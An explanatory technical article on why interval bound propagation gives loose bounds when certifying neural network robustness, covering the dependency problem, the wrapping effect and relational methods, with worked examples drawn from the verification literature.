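# Why interval bound propagation loses precision when variables depend on each other, and the relational methods proposed to fix it

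## Certifying a neural network with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that a neural network's outputs stay within certain limits for every input in a region. It replaces each neuron's value with a lower and an upper bound and computes these bounds layer by layer, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice. The resulting output bounds are often much wider than the true range, because IBP bounds each neuron separately, without tracking how neurons vary together. Several families of methods try to fix this, while other work keeps the loose bounds and trains the network until the bounds are tight enough.

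### The certification problem

The usual setting is image classification. A classifier takes a vector of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Between the input and the logits, two kinds of layer alternate. An affine layer multiplies its input vector z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, which gives Wz + b. An activation function then acts on each coordinate separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Each coordinate of a layer is called a neuron.

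A small, carefully chosen change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can switch the prediction of such a classifier. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, recounts that light vandalism to a stop sign can make an autonomous vehicle miss it. Given an input x0 that the network classifies correctly and a radius ε, certification means proving that the network predicts the same class for every input that differs from x0 by at most ε in each coordinate.

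*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) expresses this as a maximisation. For each wrong class, the goal is to find the largest value of its logit minus the true class's logit over the permitted inputs. If this maximum is below zero for every wrong class, the network is robust at x0. The same form covers any requirement that a weighted sum of the outputs stay under some threshold, so a method that solves it is useful well beyond images.

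Testing every input is infeasible. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) considers a picture of a handwritten 8 in which 84 of the brightest pixels may each become brighter, independently of one another. With 64-bit pixel values, that makes more than 10^1154 different pictures. Attack algorithms search such a region without trying every picture, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the region contains no misclassified picture. Gowal and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that moves the image step by step in the direction that most hurts the classification, on a picture of an eight with ε = 0.1. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst picture found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same region then found a picture that the network classified as a two.

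### Sound, precise and complete

A bound is *sound* if it contains every value the network can really take on the region. It is *precise* if it equals the true range, with no slack. (Authors also use the word by degrees, and call one bound more precise than another when it lies closer to the true range.)

Certification requires a sound bound, but often not a precise one. If a sound upper bound on the logit difference is below zero, the true maximum is also below zero and the proof is complete, however loose the bound is. If the bound is above zero, either a harmful perturbation exists or the bound is too loose, and the bound alone is not enough to determine which.

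A *complete* verifier decides every property correctly, given enough time. Some complete verifiers translate the network and the property into constraints for a general-purpose solver, and others split the problem into cases until each case is easy. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard in general, so the worst cases are likely to stay out of reach for any solver. In 2021, Albarghouthi put the limit of constraint-based verification at around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which was small compared with the leading networks of the time. De Palma and colleagues were more optimistic a year later, citing large gains in scale at the 2021 international verification competition.

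IBP is sound and incomplete. It answers quickly, and one of its two possible answers is "don't know".

### The rules

A *box* is a set of points whose coordinates each range over their own interval, independently of the others. The permitted inputs around x0 form a box exactly, with coordinate i ranging over [x0,i − ε, x0,i + ε]. From this box, IBP computes another that encloses the values of the next layer, and it repeats this step until it reaches the logits. It needs only two rules, which Gowal and colleagues give as follows.

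For an affine layer, describe the incoming box by its centre c, the midpoint of each interval, and its radius r, half the width of each interval. Then

- the new centre is Wc + b;
- the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

The absolute values come from assuming the worst case, in which all the inputs push output i in the same direction. If input j strays from its centre by up to r_j, it moves output i up or down by at most |W_ij| r_j, and in the worst case these effects add up. For each output taken separately, this gives the exact range over the incoming box, because the coordinates of a box vary independently and can all take their worst values at once.

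ReLU never decreases, so its smallest output comes from the smallest input and its largest output from the largest. It therefore maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for any other increasing activation, such as the sigmoid.

When the boxes reach the last layer, every logit has an interval. In the simplest check, the network is certified at x0 if the lower bound of the true class's logit is greater than the upper bound of every other logit.

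The procedure is sound because each rule produces a box that contains all of a layer's outputs for every input in the previous box, so the final box contains all the logits the network can produce from the original input box. It also takes little computation. With centres and radii, an affine layer needs two matrix products, one with W and one with |W|, while a direct calculation with lower and upper bounds needs four. Gowal and colleagues put the total at about two forward passes, or two ordinary runs of the network on one input.

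This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose the exact interval for some sum is [0.16, 0.88] and the machine keeps one decimal digit. Rounding to the nearest digit gives [0.2, 0.9], which is unsound because it excludes the values from 0.16 up to 0.2. Rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up gives [0.1, 0.9], which is sound. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks verified over the real numbers turned out not to be robust once the researchers accounted for the machine's bit-level behaviour.

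### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network is enough to show both how the rules work and where they fall short. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1]. Its hidden neurons and its output are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

s = h1 + h2

The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no bias, so the centre stays at (0, 0). The new radius uses the absolute values of the weights, so both entries equal 1 + 1 = 2. IBP therefore bounds both the sum and the difference by [−2, 2]. ReLU clips each interval to [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1. The output adds the two, so its interval has centre 2 and radius 2, which is [0, 4].

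Checking the cases by hand shows that the true range of s is [0, 2]. If both ReLUs receive positive inputs, s = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one does, s equals that ReLU's input, which is also at most 2. If neither does, s is 0. The output reaches 2, for instance, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
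| x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| s | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

Every interval is precise until the last line. There the range doubles because IBP adds the largest h1 to the largest h2, even though no single input produces both.

Suppose we want to prove that s stays below 3.5, and also that it stays below 2.5. Both statements are true because s never exceeds 2, but IBP can prove neither because its upper bound is 4. If s were the logit of a wrong class and the true class had a constant logit of 2.5, the network would be robust over the entire input box by a margin of at least 0.5, yet IBP would fail to certify it. A better method has to remove more than a quarter of the slack between 4 and 2 to prove s < 3.5, and more than three quarters to prove s < 2.5.

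IBP would also fail to prove the goal s < 1.5, which is false. A user who saw only the interval [0, 4] could not tell that this goal is false and the other two are true.

### From rounding errors to neural networks

IBP uses interval arithmetic, a much older technique from numerical analysis for tracking rounding and measurement errors as they build up through a calculation. Teruo Sunaga published a comprehensive paper on the algebra of intervals in 1958, and Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) gave the subject its modern form.

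The other ancestor is abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing computer programs that Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Analysts use it to prove that a program behaves properly on a whole set of inputs without running it on each one. They first pick an *abstract domain*, a family of shapes, such as boxes, that can enclose sets of values. For each operation in the program, they then supply an *abstract transformer*, a sound rule that turns a shape enclosing the possible inputs into a shape enclosing the possible outputs. The rules of IBP are the abstract transformers of the box domain.

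A neural network is also a program, but it has no loops whose length depends on the data. Albarghouthi dates the first use of interval arithmetic in neural network verification to a group of papers from 2018. Gehr and colleagues built AI2, an analyser that accepts boxes or richer shapes as its abstract domain, and proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) used abstract transformers during training to produce networks that could be certified. Gowal and colleagues then developed the version that made IBP popular. Using only boxes and carefully tuned training, they obtained better certified results than more sophisticated methods had.

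That success depends on the training. Gowal and colleagues concede that the bound "can be quite weak for general networks". Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) report in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that incomplete methods, including interval bounds, can verify only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail when a network has had only ordinary training. Some of the unverified images may have adversarial perturbations that the attacks missed, but a gap that large suggests that many of the failures come from the bounds.

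### Relational and non-relational domains

The box domain is *non-relational*, meaning each of its constraints mentions a single variable. A *relational* domain can also state a link between variables, such as x1 = x2. Albarghouthi illustrates the difference with the points (x, x) for x between 0 and 1, which form a diagonal line. The smallest box around that line is the entire unit square, which includes points like (0, 1) that are not on the line. Gehr and colleagues show how this difference can decide whether a proof succeeds, using the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. A zonotope, a shape whose coordinates can share sources of variation, contains seven, and a polyhedron, which is defined by linear inequalities, contains five. They then try to prove that y = 2·x1 − x2 is always at least −2, which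 is true for the four points because y never falls below −1 on them. The proof fails with the box because it contains (0, 3), where y is −3. It succeeds with the zonotope, which gives a lower bound of exactly −2. The added precision takes more computing time, and Gehr and colleagues describe the transformers for boxes as significantly faster than those for polyhedra.

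## How a box loses the relations between variables

### Using a variable twice

If x is a number between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1]. The lower bound comes from 0 − 1 and the upper bound from 1 − 0, so each uses two different values for x at once. *InTAct* (2025), a paper on training one network on a series of tasks, uses this example to explain the *dependency problem*, which occurs because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable in an expression as a separate variable. The result [−1, 1] would be correct for x − y, where x and y vary independently over [0, 1].

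The product x(1 − x) has the same problem. Both factors range over [0, 1], so interval arithmetic bounds the product by [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.25], with the maximum at x = 0.5. The product could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second.

Rewriting the expression changes the result. The same function written as x − x² gets the less precise interval [−1, 1]. Written as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², it contains x only once and gets the exact interval [0, 0.25], if squaring is treated as a single operation. Miné explains why in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*. Even if each step of an analysis uses the best possible rule, combining those rules generally doesn't give the best possible rule for the whole sequence. Rewriting a program without changing its meaning can therefore make its analysis much more or much less precise.

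A trained network can rarely be rewritten so that each input appears only once, because every input feeds many neurons and the next layer combines their outputs. Computing the exact range in one step is also impractical because the problem is generally intractable, as *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes.

In their 2021 paper on the limits of interval arithmetic, Mirman and colleagues build every ReLU network from constants, multiplication by a constant, addition, ReLU, and copying a value so that two later operations can use it. Given a box, the interval rule for each of these except copying returns exactly the set of possible results. Copying sends x to the pair (x, x). These pairs form a diagonal line, which the interval rule replaces with the full square around it. Each copy still has the correct range, and the loss of precision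 appears only when a later addition combines the two copies, because it then uses points of the square that are not on the line.

Miné gives an example in which losing the relation between variables also makes the analysis of a conditional imprecise. A program sets Y equal to X and then, if Y is at most 0, replaces Y with −X, so Y ends up as the absolute value of X. For X in [−10, 20], the true range of Y is [0, 20], but interval analysis returns [−20, 20]. Inside the conditional, the analysis restricts Y to values that are at most 0, but it doesn't restrict X because it doesn't record that X equals Y. The range of X still extends up to 20, so the range of −X extends down to −20.

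### Two affine layers

For layers without activation functions, the loss has an exact formula. Let the first layer multiply by the matrix W1 and the second by W2. Biases only shift the centre of the box, so they can be left out. Together the two layers multiply by the single matrix W2W1, and the rule for one affine layer gives the true radius of each output:

true radius = |W2W1| r

IBP applies the rule twice, first to get |W1| r and then to get

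IBP radius = |W2| |W1| r

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves the same formula for any number of affine layers. The two boxes always have the same centre, so they differ only in radius.

To compare the radii, look at the effect of input j on output i. It travels through each hidden neuron k, and the route through k contributes the product (W2)_ik (W1)_kj. The two matrices then have the entries

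- |W2W1|: |Σ_k (W2)_ik (W1)_kj|
- |W2| |W1|: Σ_k |(W2)_ik (W1)_kj|

The true radius is the absolute value of the summed routes, so positive and negative routes can cancel. IBP takes absolute values before summing, which prevents this cancellation. The IBP radius is therefore never smaller than the true radius, and an entry is the same in both matrices exactly when its non-zero terms all have the same sign.

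Without its ReLUs, the example network from the previous section computes s = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which equals 2·x1. Input x1 reaches s by two routes, each contributing +1, so both formulas give it an effect of 2. Input x2 has one route contributing +1 and one contributing −1, so its true effect is 0, but IBP counts 2. With an input radius of 1 for each variable, the true output range is [−2, 2], a radius of 2, while IBP returns [−4, 4], a radius of 4.

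Mao and colleagues also work out how restrictive it is to require that nothing cancels. Non-negative weights are enough to meet this requirement, but they aren't necessary. The requirement constrains the pattern of signs in the product W2W1. If that matrix is d × d, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs are free, for example those of one row and one column, and they determine the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 of the 100 signs are free. Ordinary training does nothing to produce such a pattern, but training on interval bounds pushes a network towards it.

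### Putting the ReLUs back

With the ReLUs in place, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). IBP's upper bound of 4 on h1 + h2 comes from the point h1 = h2 = 2. No input produces that point, because h1 equals 2 only when x1 = x2 = 1, and then h2 is 0.

Before the ReLUs, the possible pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), but IBP uses the square around it, which has twice the area. The ReLUs map the diamond onto the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and IBP again uses a square with twice the area. The long side of the triangle gives the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which would prove s ≤ 2, but a box cannot express it.

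The first affine layer loses the relation, although every interval stays exact until the second affine layer adds the two neurons. Mao and colleagues illustrate the same sequence with a two-layer classifier on the input box [−1, 1]². After the first linear and ReLU layers, the IBP box is still the smallest box around the true values, but it contains many points that the network never produces. After the next linear layer, the box is too wide. The wrong logit minus the right one never exceeds −0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP can only bound the difference by 0.6. The smallest box around the true outputs would have been enough to prove robustness, but IBP gives a wider one because it replaces the true set with a box after every layer.

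### Where dependence comes from

Variables in a network most often depend on each other because neurons share inputs. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input, and in a convolutional layer, neighbouring neurons receive overlapping patches of the image. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, give a small ReLU network whose output has an interval upper bound of 5. The output could reach 5 only if one hidden neuron equalled 5 while another equalled 6, and no permitted input produces both values.

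Shared inputs alone do not make IBP imprecise, however. Let a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 + 2·x2, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. IBP bounds a by [−2, 2] and b by [−3, 3], so it bounds a + b by [−5, 5]. This is exact, because x1 = x2 = 1 maximises both a and b. The difference b − a is just x2, which ranges over [−1, 1], but IBP returns [−5, 5]. The box around (a, b) is the same in both cases, but the missing relation between a and b matters only when the next layer gives them weights of opposite sign.

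Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so the two terms in the sum depend on each other. Suppose a block computes −0.5x and a skip connection adds x back. For x in [−1, 1], the sum is 0.5x, which ranges over [−0.5, 0.5]. IBP instead adds the intervals [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to get [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times as wide.

A ReLU's output also depends on its input. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) shows this for an *unstable* ReLU, one whose input can be either negative or positive. The true pairs of input and output lie on a bent line, but the two intervals allow every pair in a rectangle. Suppose a skip connection carries the input z past the ReLU and a later layer computes z − ReLU(z). For z in [−1, 1], the true range is [−1, 0], but interval propagation gives [−2, 1]. Precision is also lost when the ReLU is always on. Its output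 then equals its input, so the difference is always zero, but the computed interval has a positive width.

Products of variables add a further source, which matters for attention, the operation at the core of transformer networks. Attention computes scores by multiplying pairs of numbers that depend on the same inputs. If both numbers equal x and x lies in [−1, 1], their product x² lies in [0, 1], but multiplying the intervals gives [−1, 1]. Attention then uses the scores to take a weighted average of other values, with weights that add up to 1. Miné analyses a small average of this kind,

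T = X·Y − X·Z + Z

with X in [0, 1], Y in [0, 0.1] and Z in [0, 0.2]. T always lies between Y and Z, so its true range is [0, 0.2]. Plain intervals give [−0.2, 0.3], a range that extends past both ends. Miné's method for simplifying the expression before evaluating it narrows this to [0, 0.3]. The same result follows from writing T as X·Y + (1 − X)·Z, which removes the repeated Z but still uses X twice. Polyhedra don't help with the original formula, because they track linear relations and the formula multiplies variables.

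### Rotation and the wrapping effect

Under repeated rotation, the true set keeps its size and shape while the box around it grows without limit. Rotating the square [−1, 1]² by 45 degrees stands it on one corner, and the smallest box around it is then √2 (about 1.41) times as wide as the original square. A second 45-degree rotation returns the true square to its original outline, but IBP rotates the enlarged box, including the four corners outside the true set, and draws a still larger box around the result.

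| Turns of 45° | Half-width of the smallest box around the true set | Half-width of the IBP box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

After eight turns, every point is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. This is the *wrapping effect*, which *InTAct* describes as repeatedly enclosing a box's image in a larger upright box.

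The two-layer formula explains the numbers. Every entry of the rotation matrix R is 1/√2 or −1/√2, so the matrix of their absolute values, |R|, multiplies the radius (1, 1) by √2. Eight true turns, R⁸, leave every point unchanged, but eight IBP steps multiply the radius by (√2)⁸ = 16. A turn of 90 degrees would cause no loss, since it only swaps the coordinates and changes a sign.

The wrapping effect is the dependency problem in geometric form. After two turns, each coordinate depends on each of the original coordinates by two routes, and some of these routes cancel. Similarly, the first layer of the example network turns and stretches the input square into a diamond, and the second layer's bounds are looser because they are computed from the box around that diamond. A ReLU network can also contain the full sequence of eight turns if its biases are large enough to keep every neuron positive,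 even over the widened boxes, because the ReLUs then change nothing.

### How depth compounds the loss

For L affine layers, the true radius is |W_L ⋯ W2W1| r and the IBP radius is |W_L| ⋯ |W2| |W1| r. Each hidden layer multiplies the number of routes from an input to an output, and IBP adds the absolute values of the weight products along these routes. Mao and colleagues measure the loss of precision by the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius, which they call *tightness*. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. They prove that in networks of affine layers with random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

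A rough calculation shows why tightness falls exponentially with depth. Suppose the weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, and a hidden layer has n neurons. Each input then has n routes to each output. Their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the size of their sum grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. Tightness is therefore about 1.25/√n, or one eighth for a layer of 100 neurons. Each further hidden layer of that width multiplies tightness by roughly one eighth, so with three hidden layers the IBP interval is about 500 times as wide as the true range.

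In a ReLU network the formula is exact only for regions so small that no ReLU switches on or off inside them. Mao and colleagues treat it as an approximation for larger regions, noting that only about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and perturbation sizes that researchers usually study.

ReLUs cut off any excess below zero, which is why the lower bound in the example network is exact. But excess above zero can make IBP treat a constant output as variable. Suppose a neuron's input really ranges over [−3, −1], so its output is always 0, but accumulated excess has widened the interval to [−5, 1]. IBP then gives the output the interval [0, 1], which adds width to every neuron it feeds. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) explains that loose intervals also give exact solvers more cases to search, because the standard encoding of a ReLU network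 needs a yes-or-no variable for every neuron whose input interval extends to both sides of zero.

Szász and Bánhelyi measured the width of output intervals under plain interval arithmetic and under a symbolic method that carries formulas in the input variables from layer to layer. The table shows the average width for four networks with ordinary training and input intervals 0.02 wide.

| Layers × neurons per layer | Plain intervals | Symbolic method | Ratio (approximate) |
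|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 4.70 | 0.62 | 8 |
| 3 × 100 | 9.62 | 0.56 | 17 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 1,088.51 | 1.20 | 900 |
| 6 × 500 | 35.15 | 0.08 | 440 |

The symbolic bounds are also sound, so the true ranges are no wider than those in the third column, and the ratios, if anything, understate the loss. The four networks differ in both depth and width, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Still, the excess is modest in the smallest network and very large in the two large ones, as the theory suggests.

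### A robust network that intervals cannot certify

Mirman and colleagues open their 2021 paper with a figure of a network that has one input and is robust, although interval arithmetic fails to prove it. The network classifies a number by the sign of its output f(x). It should return a positive value near 0 and a negative value near −2 and 2. A network with the behaviour in the figure is

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x)

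g1 = ReLU(2 − h1 − h2), g2 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2)

f = g1 − ReLU(1 − g2)

The sum h1 + h2 equals |x|, so g1 is positive only when |x| < 2, and g2 only when |x| > 2. The output is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = −2 and x = 2. It crosses zero at x = −1 and x = 1, halfway between neighboring points, so the network correctly classifies every input less than 1 away from one of the three points.

The figure shows the intervals L = [−3, −1], M = [−1, 1] and R = [1, 3] passing through the network. L behaves like R with h1 and h2 swapped.

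| Quantity | M, by IBP | M, true range | R, by IBP | R, true range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| h2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 |
| g1 | [0, 2] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| g2 | 0 | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| f | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |

IBP returns [−1, 1] for all three intervals, so it cannot distinguish the classes. On M, the imprecision starts with h1 and h2. At most one of them can be positive, since x and −x are never both positive, but the box contains h1 = h2 = 1. At that unreachable point g1 is 0, which lowers the lower bound of f to −1.

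On R, the interval for h1 + h2 is exact, and propagation loses precision one layer later. At most one of g1 and g2 can be positive, because one is positive only when h1 + h2 is below 2 and the other only when it is above 2. But the box contains the point g1 = g2 = 1, where f would be 1.

In the figure, the true values for M and R after the second affine layer lie on two line segments that meet only at an endpoint. The boxes around those segments overlap in a whole region, so from then on the IBP bounds include some of the same values for inputs of different classes.

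IBP can certify smaller intervals. For α below 1, it gives f a lower bound of 1 − 2α within a distance α of 0, and an upper bound of 2α − 1 within α of 2 or −2. These bounds have the right sign when α is below 0.5, so IBP certifies this network for half the radius at which it is actually robust. Another network might do better on the same three points, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022), in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, show that choosing the right network cannot always solve the problem.

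### What a box keeps

Each step of IBP is exact on its own, giving the true range of a single ReLU over an interval or of a single affine output over a box. *InTAct* uses this by bounding the change in one affine layer at a time, so each input coordinate enters each output only once and the bounds are exact.

An affine output reaches its upper and lower bounds at opposite corners of the input box. Two outputs of the same layer usually reach their bounds at different corners, so bounding each output separately loses the relation between them. A box can therefore give the exact range of every output and still be too imprecise to prove a property that involves several of them.

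Every neuron in the first hidden layer therefore has an exact interval, before and after its ReLU. Deeper layers keep exact intervals too if the network never uses a value twice, because the terms in every sum are then independent. Relational methods cannot tighten the bounds in that case. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) makes this point about a sum of independent inputs, where symbolic bound propagation reduces to ordinary interval arithmetic.

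Networks that do reuse values can also have exact intervals, provided that nothing cancels. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes how IBP handles a layer with non-negative weights and an activation function that never decreases. IBP evaluates the layer once at the lower ends of its input intervals and once at the upper ends. If every layer is of this kind, the final bounds are the network's outputs at two opposite corners of the input box. Both corners are permitted inputs, so the bounds are exact at any depth.

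## Output properties that a box cannot check

IBP's output box is often wider than the true output ranges, but even the tightest box may not be enough to verify a property that links several outputs. It may contain combinations of values that violate the property but that the network never produces.

The tightest box is enough to check a property that bounds each output separately. Suppose a controller outputs a steering angle and a speed, and we want the angle to stay between −10 and 10 degrees and the speed between 0 and 50. The permitted outputs form a box, so the controller meets the requirement exactly when the tightest box around its outputs lies inside the permitted box. If we instead require a small angle or a low speed, so that a sharp turn is acceptable at low speed, the permitted outputs no longer form a box, and the tightest box around the controller's outputs may contain a sharp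 turn at high speed that the controller never makes.

The table gives a small example of each common kind of linking property. Every property listed is true, and the last column gives a point that lies in the tightest box but violates the property.

| Property | Outputs | Violating point in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Order: y1 > y2 | y1 = h + 1, y2 = h, with h in [0, 10] | (1, 10) |
| Sum to one: p1 + p2 = 1 | p2 = 1 − p1, with p1 in [0.3, 0.9] | (0.9, 0.7) |
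| Mutual exclusion: y1 and y2 never both positive | y1 = t, y2 = −t, with t in [−1, 1] | (1, 1) |
| Implication: if r > 0.5, then b > 0.5 | b = r + 0.1, with r in [0.2, 0.8] | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Equality: y1 = y2 | y1 = y2 = h, with h in [0, 10] | (0, 10) |
| Two runs: inputs at most 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.1 apart | f(x) = x and f(x′) = x′, with x and x′ in [0, 1] | (0, 1) |

### Order between logits

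Robust classification depends on the order of the logits. In the first row of the table, the tightest intervals are [1, 11] for y1 and [0, 10] for y2. The simple check compares y1's lower bound, 1, with y2's upper bound, 10, and fails. Subtracting the intervals gives [−9, 11] for y1 − y2, although the difference is always 1.

The standard fix is to subtract before taking intervals. The last layer is affine, so the difference between two logits is also an affine function of the last hidden layer. Its weights and bias are the first logit's minus the second's. Here the merged weight is 1 − 1 = 0 and the merged bias is 1 − 0 = 1, so IBP returns exactly 1. A classifier with k classes needs k − 1 such differences in place of its k logits, which adds almost no computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes a more general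 version, in which the verifier treats the function that scores the outputs as part of the network and checks that the score is never negative. For a network that makes hiring decisions, for example, the score is the output for "yes" minus the output for "no".

Merging gives the exact range of the difference over the box around the last hidden layer, but it can't recover precision that IBP lost before that layer. In the two-neuron example from the first section, where the true class has a constant logit of 2.5, the merged difference s − 2.5 still has an upper bound of 1.5, because the slack is in the box around h1 and h2. Merging also fails if h reaches the two logits through separate neurons. Suppose two hidden neurons, u and v, both equal h, and the logits are y1 = u + 1 and y2 = v. The interval for the merged difference, u − v + 1, is [−9, 11] again.

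Each merged difference also gets its own interval. This works for robustness, which requires every difference to be positive. A weaker requirement, such as the true class scoring above at least one of two rivals, can hold because one difference is negative only where the other is positive, but separate intervals lose this relation.

### Probabilities that sum to one

Many classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities:

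p_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

For the two logits h + 1 and h, p1 equals e/(e + 1), or about 0.731, whatever the value of h. If interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as independent, the upper bound on p1 is e¹¹/(e + 1), which is about 16,100. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(y1) gives

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(y2 − y1))

This removes the repeated use of y1 and keeps the bounds between 0 and 1, but they are still about 0.0001 and 0.99998. Computing y2 − y1 from the merged last layer gives the exact value.

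Even exact bounds on each probability do not capture the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. If p1 lies in [0.3, 0.9] and p2 lies in [0.1, 0.7], the box contains pairs with sums from 0.4 to 1.6. *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar et al., 2024) keeps the sum constraint in a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty. The network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. These bounds define a *credal set*, a convex set of probability distributions, which is the part of the box where the probabilities add up to 1.

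Wang and colleagues also tighten the intervals so that every bound is reachable by a valid distribution. Suppose three classes have lower bounds of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first class can't have a probability above 0.7, because the other two probabilities total at least 0.3. If its upper bound was 0.9, lowering it to 0.7 excludes no valid distribution. The smaller box still doesn't enforce the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, the two-class intervals [0.3, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.7] can't be tightened further, but most points in their box aren't distributions.

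### Mutual exclusion and implication

Suppose t and −t are a vehicle's scores for turning left and turning right, so they are never both positive. The box around them contains (1, 1), so it can't prove this property. Merging still can, because the sum t + (−t) is always 0 and two positive numbers can't add up to 0. The linear statement that the sum is 0 is stronger than the property but easier to check.

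That trick doesn't always work. If the network ends with ReLUs, the outputs are ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), and the possible output pairs form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Any convex set that contains both segments also contains (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where both outputs are positive. Zonotopes and polyhedra are convex, so they fail here too, and the proof has to treat t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0 as separate cases.

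For the implication in the table, let r be the probability that there is a red light and b the probability that the vehicle brakes. The rule "if r > 0.5, then b > 0.5" means the same as "r ≤ 0.5 or b > 0.5". A box can prove it only if r ≤ 0.5 for every input in the region or b > 0.5 for every input in the region. Otherwise the box has a corner where r > 0.5 and b ≤ 0.5, which violates the rule.

Expressing the rule as a single number doesn't change this. Boetius and colleagues allow minimum and maximum functions in their scores, so a verifier could check that the larger of 0.5 − r and b − 0.5 is always positive. With b = r + 0.1 and r in [0.2, 0.8], the score's true minimum is 0.05, at r = 0.45. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms by [−0.3, 0.3] and [−0.2, 0.4], so its lower bound on the score is −0.2. Merging can prove the rule if r and b are affine outputs of the same layer, because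 b − r is always 0.1.

### Equality and agreement between two runs

A box can prove that two outputs are equal only if both intervals are the same single number. Equality matters when engineers change a network, for example by pruning its weights, and want to show that it still behaves like the original. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider the easiest case, two identical copies of a network given the same input. Their network has the same weights as the two-neuron example from the first section, but its inputs lie in [0, 1].

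| What the analysis keeps | Bounds on the difference between the copies |
|---|---|
| IBP's box for each copy, [0, 3] | [−3, 3] |
| The tightest box for each copy, [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| A separate zonotope for each copy, then subtraction | [−1, 1] |
| A zonotope that tracks the difference itself | [0, 0] |

The tightest box is a third narrower than IBP's box. The rest of the slack arises because a box does not record that both copies have the same input.

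The same problem arises when one network runs on two different inputs. Ordinary, or *local*, robustness fixes an input x0 and compares every nearby x with it. *Global* robustness covers all pairs:

for all x and x′ with |x − x′| ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Athavale and colleagues point out that no useful classifier gives x and x′ the same class whenever they are close, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. One solution is to require agreement only where the network is confident, meaning the softmax probability of its predicted class exceeds a threshold τ. An asymmetric version of the property applies when only x is required to have high confidence. Athavale and colleagues propose a symmetric version that applies only when both inputs have high confidence. If a small change turns a picture that the network calls a dog with 95% confidence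 into one it calls a cat with 60% confidence, the pair violates the asymmetric property at τ = 0.8, but not the symmetric one.

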